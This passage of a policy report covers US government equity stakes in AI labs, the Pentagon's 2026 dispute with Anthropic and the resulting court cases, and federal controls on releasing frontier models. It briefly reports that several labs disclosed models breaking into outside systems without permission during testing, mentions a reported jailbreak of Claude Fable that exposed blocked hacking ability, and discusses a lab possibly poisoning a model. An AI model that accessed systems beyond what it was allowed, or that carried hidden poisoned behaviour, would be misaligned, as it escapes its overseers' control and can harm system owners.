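Other deals gave the government more power. To win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, U.S. Steel gave the White House a "golden share", which lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This single share gives officials powers they lack at Intel, so the terms of a shareholding matter more than its size. By June 2026 the government held some kind of stake in about 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

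### The June 2026 debate over the labs

OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the public should have a stake in AI companies. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund", which would invest in AI developers and in other companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households. By June, senior officials had held preliminary talks with Altman and other AI executives about companies voluntarily giving shares to the government, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

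On June 5, Trump confirmed the talks and told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". He said this would make the public a partner of the companies, and that people would like AI better if they shared in its success. He did not give a percentage or suggest that the government would tell the labs what to build. The plan's details were still changing, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

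Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, sought a far larger public stake in AI companies. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent of a company's equity, payable in shares, on any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them, so Google's parent, Alphabet, would have to split its AI work from the rest.

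Seven commissioners would manage the shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Each year the fund would pay out 5 percent of its value. Sanders estimates the fund at $7 trillion, which would allow about $1,000 for every American. Since most AI companies pay small dividends or none, the commissioners would probably have to sell shares to fund the payout, and each sale would reduce the fund's shareholder votes.

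Unlike the Intel deal, Sanders's bill would give public officials real power. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says the commissioners would use their votes to block harmful decisions. With half the votes, they could block anything that needs a shareholder majority, and they would have great influence over the choice of directors, who appoint the chief executive. They could use that influence to change a lab's research. But under the bill they would have to promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, and Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. A commission that followed those instructions would be unlikely to organize a race to superintelligence.

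David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, opposed any government ownership. He wrote that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that was already happening. He warned that a government that controlled AI could watch its citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behavior, and that the United States might beat China but end up with a similar system. These dangers depend on officials controlling the models, so they apply much more to Sanders's voting shares than to a small nonvoting stake. Sacks also blamed the labs' leaders for frightening the public with predictions of mass unemployment, and said he could almost support Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax".

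Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a software company that sells to the military and intelligence agencies, thought nationalization was close and said he had been warning other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Karp deals with the government constantly, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he was also using the threat to persuade companies to stop attributing their layoffs to AI, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. He expected nationalization to come from public anger over jobs, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to come from fear of China and of the technology itself. Angry voters would be more likely to demand money or protection from layoffs than a secret research site.

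### OpenAI's offer and the response

In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company and that talks were at an early stage. The stake would be worth over $42 billion at the valuation of more than $850 billion given by Fortune (2026). OpenAI wanted the other labs to hand over similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of doing so. Anthropic had supported the general idea of public funds with stakes in AI, but was reportedly not discussing its own shares with the administration.

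Altman argues that a financial stake is the best way for the public to share in AI's gains. OpenAI also had other reasons to make the offer. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the labs may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A lab might therefore give the government shares to protect its own independence, expecting officials to treat a company more gently if its success pays for checks to voters.

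No lab had publicly agreed to transfer shares by early December 2026. Trump would find it hard to repeat the Intel deal, because the frontier labs have no multibillion-dollar federal grants that he could convert into equity. He would need the companies to donate their shares or Congress to act.

Congress has shown little interest. Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass under Republican control, and like other pending bills it will lapse in January 2027. Many Republicans also disliked Trump's version, according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*, though Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio called the Intel deal "brilliant". Ohio's other Republican senator, Jon Husted, introduced a bill on June 16 that would make the government sell its stakes in private companies and use the money to pay down the national debt.

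That same day, the Senate Armed Services Committee filed a defense bill that would give a Pentagon office $250 million to invest in companies. The office could invest only in critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026). The committee was willing to let the Pentagon own shares, but its list excludes AI labs.

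### Arguments for and against public ownership

In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed nationalizing the labs if they fail financially. They argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the labs may never earn back what they spend. A frontier model is expensive to train and becomes outdated within months. The leading models are much alike, which pushes prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

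If investors lost patience, Schneier and Sanders would have the government split each company in two. The researchers would work in public institutions such as the national laboratories, under congressional supervision. The data centers would become regulated utilities that sell computing and have local or regional owners. They want no rescue for executives and investors, and civil service pay for researchers.

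Their premise was not yet true of Anthropic, which in June was on course for its first profitable quarter, with annualized revenue approaching $47 billion. The plan would also be difficult to carry out. Schneier and Sanders point out that Congress already manages about $200 billion a year of research and development, but OpenAI's spending plan alone averages about $170 billion a year. Google and Meta could also hire away staff who were unwilling to work for a civil service salary. A public lab would probably have to run fewer and smaller training runs. Schneier and Sanders would welcome that, since they regard AGI as a fanciful goal and want useful public services instead. Their plan would therefore not create a government AGI project, even though it would nationalize two of the leading labs outright.

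Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalization. His main argument is that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches will work. Competing companies find out by trying many of them, while a government that co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and methods to support. If the public needs a share of the wealth or protection from harm, Thierer would use broad taxes and general regulations.

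This is a good argument against running research from Washington, but a weaker one against small stakes. The government has owned part of Intel since 2025 without any right to choose its chip designs. With small stakes in AI labs, however, the government would profit when the existing labs did well while also writing the rules for AI, so it might protect those labs from new competitors. The American Action Forum, another free-market group, raises this concern and notes that the government has never before taken direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms.

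### Bills that name nationalization

At least one bill in Congress mentions nationalization. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would direct the Energy Department to set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. According to the text on congress.wiki, the program would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

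The bill would require officials to write down options and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, but it would not itself nationalize anything. The clause's stated purpose is "preventing or managing" superintelligence, so a government might nationalize the labs to stop them. Still, the wording shows that senators from both parties could discuss nationalization seriously while the administration was deregulating. An existing plan would also shorten the delay between a frightening event and a takeover, which matters because Aschenbrenner's forecast leaves little time. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, and it too will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it first.

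### A share of the profits and command of the research

Public shareholdings do not mean that The Project has begun, though they are easily mistaken for its beginning. In the original Manhattan Project, the Army directed companies that it did not own. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Army decided what the plant would make, but DuPont still belonged to its shareholders. By contrast, the government owns almost a tenth of Intel but does not direct its engineers.

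A fund that paid dividends to households could make a government takeover of the labs less attractive. Its value would depend on the labs' commercial success, so moving their best researchers and computers to a secret program would reduce it. Voters used to a yearly payment would probably complain. Officials might still go ahead if they believed that AGI would decide the contest with China.

A government that is already a shareholder can ask for more control. The next time a lab needs a favor, the government could seek a board seat or a golden share with a veto over sending model weights abroad. A veto would only let officials block decisions. To direct research, they would need the power to appoint the lab's leaders or approve its plans, and they could get that power through a contract without buying shares.

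A 5 percent stake on Intel's terms would therefore barely change the odds of a government AGI project, but a much smaller stake would raise them a great deal if it came with the right to choose the head of research. In June, Fortune reported that neither Sanders's plan nor the administration's had settled basic governance questions, including whether a public fund would vote its shares. Sanders's bill specifies this, but the administration has not.

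## Military contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government already has contracts with the frontier labs, but these cover the use of finished models and leave research to the companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling. The sums are small for companies of this size. Anthropic would receive at most $100 million a year, about 0.2 percent of its annualized revenue in June 2026, so the contract alone gave the department little leverage over the company. When Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its model Claude, officials targeted the rest of its business as well.

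### How the military gets a frontier model

Judge Rita Lin described the government's use of Claude in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon. Intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. The department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

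Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Once a model is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model and deliver it in place of the old one.

Anthropic relied mainly on its contract terms to limit what the military did with Claude. By January 2026 those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. They forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

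### The argument over "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in emails that he did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address. If he is right, a promise to obey the law gives Americans less protection from surveillance than it seems to.

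The department replied, reasonably, that elected officials and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier that adds its own prohibitions is making military policy without having been elected. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department also says it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The two sides may therefore have disagreed very little about what the military should do in the near future, even though they disagreed about who should decide.

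On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. The demand therefore applied to all the labs, and would have applied to Anthropic even if Amodei had never spoken about it publicly.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions.

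Lin later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile. If the government needed Claude enough to compel Anthropic to provide it, officials could hardly also believe that using it endangered the country.

It is unclear whether the Act would have worked. Its Title I power over federal contracts may not let the president dictate every term or demand a product that a company does not make. The blogger jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, doubts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that existing law clearly lets the government compel even ordinary manufacturers to make new products. Anthropic's case was somewhat easier for the government because Claude Gov already existed and the disputed limits were in a contract, so officials could have demanded the same model on different terms. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act, so the courts never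 had to decide.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to make the transition. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing power and also sell to the military. Such a ban could do far more damage than losing a $200 million contract.

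Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the military, which shows that Hegseth had an alternative supplier ready when he acted. Under his January order, OpenAI's contract should include the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. He was writing about a rival on the day he lost a customer, so there is reason to partly discount his judgment.

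### Two designations

Hegseth made the formal determinations on March 3 under two laws, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in its appeal brief. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress first passed in 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might use the supplier's products for sabotage or spying. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

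Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo the day before. He warned that the military would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company, which might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also accused Anthropic of demanding a role in approving operations and of attacking the department through the press. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them for permission to go beyond one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei assured the department that the company did not object to that use.

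Michael still seemed to want a deal. On March 4, the day after the designations, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Meanwhile, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued on March 9. The designations rested on different laws, so it had to challenge them in different courts, which reached different results from the start.

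| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | Suspended on March 26 | Left in force on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, September 25 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

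### The California ruling

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To win on this claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still defeat the claim by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

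The timing helped Anthropic's case. Its limits had been in place for two years, and in that time officials had cleared the company for secret work and praised Claude. Hegseth first mentioned a supply-chain designation after the dispute had reached the press, and he and Trump acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have acted on the contract refusal alone, but this did not persuade Lin.

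She also ruled that officials had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She found that Anthropic did not fit the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version.

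This argument is better than the original one. A lab shapes a model's behavior in training and could hide something that testers miss. But OpenAI or Google could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The danger is a reason to test models thoroughly and use several suppliers rather than single out Anthropic.

By the time Lin suspended the government's actions in March, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

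Lin's ruling allowed the military to switch from Claude to another supplier, but barred officials from trying to ruin Anthropic. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government. The objection explains well why the department might refuse to sign Anthropic's contract, but it does much less to justify Hegseth's ban on unrelated business.

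### The appeals ruling

The appeals judges in Washington deferred more to the government. When they declined in April to suspend the Section 4713 designation, they weighed a financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that Hegseth had to consider milder measures first. Dunbar said the government could choose not to buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In early June, the department reviewed the designation and kept it.

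Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the government on September 25. He found that the department had enough evidence that continued use of Claude created a risk covered by the 2018 Act. He considered it the secretary's job to weigh the dangers of a new technology, and concluded that Hegseth had broken neither the Act nor the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

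The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. It does not revive Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

The government told the appeals court in September that both rulings could stand because the two designations were separate actions under separate laws. That is correct on the statutes, but the constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile, because Lin found unlawful retaliation and Katsas found no violation in the same dispute.

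Anthropic raised this conflict on October 13, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians also urged the court to take the case.

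The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but for now the Section 4713 designation is less secure than the September ruling suggests.

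### NSPM-11 and the other labs

While the lawsuits continued, Trump turned some of the department's demands into general policy. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, he told the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". He gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that their staff would no longer have weaker models than the public.

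The White House memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system on which the armed forces depend. A company may not substantially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Claude Gov may already have met most of this standard, since Anthropic could not access the models after delivery. It is less clear whether a contractual ban on certain uses counts as an ability to "prevent use", and officials will be the first to interpret that phrase.

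As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. This includes work done as a subcontractor. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for important missions and must report each one to the White House. The clause lets officials drop a lab without calling it a threat to national security. Dunbar had recommended this simpler course in court.

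Trump also gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warns that the update could radically change American practice. The update bears directly on Anthropic's objection, because "any lawful use" allows more whenever officials loosen the rules that define it.

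The memorandum offers evidence both for and against the forecast of a government AGI project. It gives officials more control over the models they buy and a quicker way to punish suppliers, but they would use that control on delivered systems. The memorandum does not let them choose what a lab trains next, except by offering to buy it.

### Why the government did not seize Anthropic

Hegseth tried to dictate terms and then shut Anthropic out, but he did not take it over. There is little evidence that this was restraint, though people who doubt the forecast could read it that way. Trump threatened criminal consequences, Hegseth tried to cut the company off from much of the economy, and the administration later used export controls against Anthropic's models.

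Officials might still have held back out of self-interest. Imagining an escalation of the dispute, jhallard argues that if a government forces a lab to hand over a model, competitors will surpass that model within months. If the government also dictates how the lab trains its models, senior researchers leave, investors become alarmed and the next model is delayed, so the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier. The argument is plausible because leading researchers are rich and can easily move to a rival, but there is no evidence that Hegseth reasoned this way. It also would not apply to officials who thought an existing model was already powerful enough to be decisive, or who wanted to stop AI development altogether.

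Lack of legal power is a better explanation. The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government requisition property. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to do so. Hegseth had much clearer authority to stop buying Claude. Anthropic lost its lawsuits only on the designation that excludes it from Pentagon work, which confirms this difference. If the law was the main obstacle, the next dispute will probably also end in exclusion, unless a shock leads Congress to grant new powers.

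The best explanation for why the government didn't seize Anthropic is that Hegseth thought he could do without it. He told Amodei in person about the other suppliers, and OpenAI's deal followed within hours. A government has little reason to seize a company when another is willing to supply a similar model. This would also explain why Hegseth mentioned the Defense Production Act and then dropped it, though doubts about the law may have contributed.

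Events in April complicate this explanation, because parts of the government were willing to work with Anthropic again when it had a model that its rivals could not match. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and offered it to selected partners for defensive security work. The National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, reportedly began using it, and Amodei discussed cooperation with senior White House officials. The department was defending its designation of Anthropic in court at the time.

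The next dispute will depend most on whether officials have other labs to buy from. As long as several labs have models of similar quality, officials can punish one and buy from another. If one lab gained a long lead, or if all the leading labs insisted on the same limits, excluding them would mean giving up the best AI. The Cairo Review expects the state to demand guaranteed access and the power to override a company's limits once the military depends on frontier models. Trump's policy of buying from several labs makes dependence on one company less likely, but it cannot keep the labs' models equally good. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, officials believe the technology will decide a war, so they would not exclude the only company that had it.

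## Federal control over model releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced its hacking model Mythos while the Pentagon was trying to exclude the company from military work. The announcement changed how the federal government dealt with every frontier lab. Although Congress had passed no law requiring labs to delay releases, over the following months officials forced Anthropic to withdraw a version of Mythos from public use, asked OpenAI to hold back a launch, and reportedly rejected other models in secret.

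### Why Mythos changed minds

Partners with early access to Mythos could use it to repair flaws in their own software, but criminals or foreign spies with the same model could exploit those flaws to break in. After a year of promising the labs freedom from regulation, the administration was considering an executive order on testing powerful models before release, the New York Times reported on May 4.

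In *White House working group on AI*, a Future of Life Institute statement, Hardin (2026) called Mythos a "wakeup call" and welcomed the plan as an admission that big technology companies cannot regulate themselves. The institute had wanted stricter rules for years, which inclined it to read the news that way. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also names Mythos as the trigger for the order Trump eventually signed.

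Earlier warnings were mostly about what future systems might do, and officials could dismiss them as speculation or salesmanship. But Mythos already existed, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which itself breaks into foreign networks, was reportedly using it that spring and was well placed to judge whether Anthropic was exaggerating.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that the government didn't need new legislation to prepare for more capable models. It pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI examine their models before release since 2024, and suggested that labs agree to hand over any model with new abilities a few weeks early to give officials time to respond. The institute warned that a regulatory choke point would become "a tool of political power". Trump's order kept the process voluntary, as the institute preferred, but moved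 the most important decision from CAISI to the NSA.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2. He had declined to sign an earlier draft, apparently because it looked too much like regulation. The final text gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, down from 90 in the leaked draft.

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the review. Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to set it up.

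1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA chooses the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and other security officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
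5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early.

The 30 days come before a model's release to partners, not its release to the public. Trump set no limit on how long a model may stay with the partners, so a company that took part in every step could wait much longer than a month to release its model publicly.

The threshold also depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers. Biden's reporting rule had a different weakness, because it was based on the computing used in training and not on what the finished model could do. Companies could calculate for themselves whether they had passed Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, but under Trump's order officials tell a lab its test results only when they consider it appropriate.

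The NSA is a natural choice to judge models' hacking ability. But it also collects intelligence by exploiting software flaws, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. The 2025 AI Action Plan had put CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, in charge of evaluating frontier models. Under the new order, the department is only one of the bodies the lead agencies consult.

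Trump ended the section with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This protects the labs less than it seems to, because the disclaimer covers only that section and a later clause preserves whatever powers the agencies have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab could not sue officials for ignoring the disclaimer.

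Most of the rest concerns defense against hackers. Trump told agencies to improve the security of federal computers, give hospitals, local banks and utilities better tools, and set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials would coordinate fixes for software flaws. He provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary review could fail if a major developer refuses to join, the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the danger. The files the government collects about the models would also be an attractive target for spies.

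### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On Friday, June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models without using the new review. The models were Mythos 5 and its newly released public version, Claude Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. Americans lost access to Fable too, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably identify its foreign users.

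According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the immediate cause was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. If the report was right, anyone with a Fable account might have been able to use some of the hacking ability that Anthropic had tried to block. That would be a serious reason to act quickly, but a ban on foreigners is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since Americans commit computer crimes too. Officials probably chose it because export law was the quickest tool available.

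Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The decision also came after customers had begun to depend on the model. Because the administration was fighting Anthropic in two courts, outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about hackers or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress shares that suspicion but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

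Fable returned to the market after the ban. By November 2026 Anthropic had a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, on general release.

### OpenAI's delayed launch

OpenAI had its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, ready two weeks after the Commerce Department acted. Before announcing them on June 26, the company showed the government its plans and the models' abilities. It initially gave the models only to "a small group of trusted partners," which it said the government had requested. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

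It isn't clear how much say officials had over the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which companies were taking part, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted them. If officials could reject partners, they were deciding which companies got the best AI first rather than just monitoring the launch.

On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The restriction had lasted only twelve days, but even a short delay can help a rival. Officials had obtained the delay before the framework was due, so OpenAI complied before a formal procedure existed.

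The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. It held a Pentagon contract, it was about to offer the government a 5 percent stake, and its own staff may have thought the models risky. An unspoken threat is hard to prove, since giving in to one would look much like cooperating out of goodwill.

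### The unpublished framework

On August 4, three days after the deadline in Trump's order, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. The administration reportedly finalized the voluntary framework that week but refused to publish it. Smaller labs were unhappy, since a company that cannot read the rules has trouble planning a release around them and cannot tell whether larger competitors know more.

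Several senators wrote to the administration asking for details of the framework, but it was still secret by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether a lab that takes part may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces come from the same critic and are not independent evidence.

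Officials have good reason to classify the test, because if the tasks were public, labs could train their models to do badly on them and foreign hackers could learn what American officials fear most. This doesn't justify hiding the procedure, since officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can object.

### The September accord

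In public, Trump continued to argue that the companies should look after safety themselves. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The text is one page long, excluding signatures.

Under the accord summarized in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to set up four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team then checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor checks again. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives reports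 from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find. The companies must also keep their models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such incidents during testing, and Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude getting into outside systems without permission.

The government has no role in any of the four layers. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then the accord adds no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as Washington choosing to rely on self-regulation in response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility",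 but Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start". The vice president said at the White House that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence", signed the same day, is a separate document (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It does not affect what the companies may release.

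### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, as members. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

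Trump described the group's job as coordinating the federal effort to keep the country ahead in AI. It is also supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations, companies that run critical infrastructure, and AI labs. Trump announced the group on social media, which gives it no legal powers, though its members bring the powers of their own agencies.

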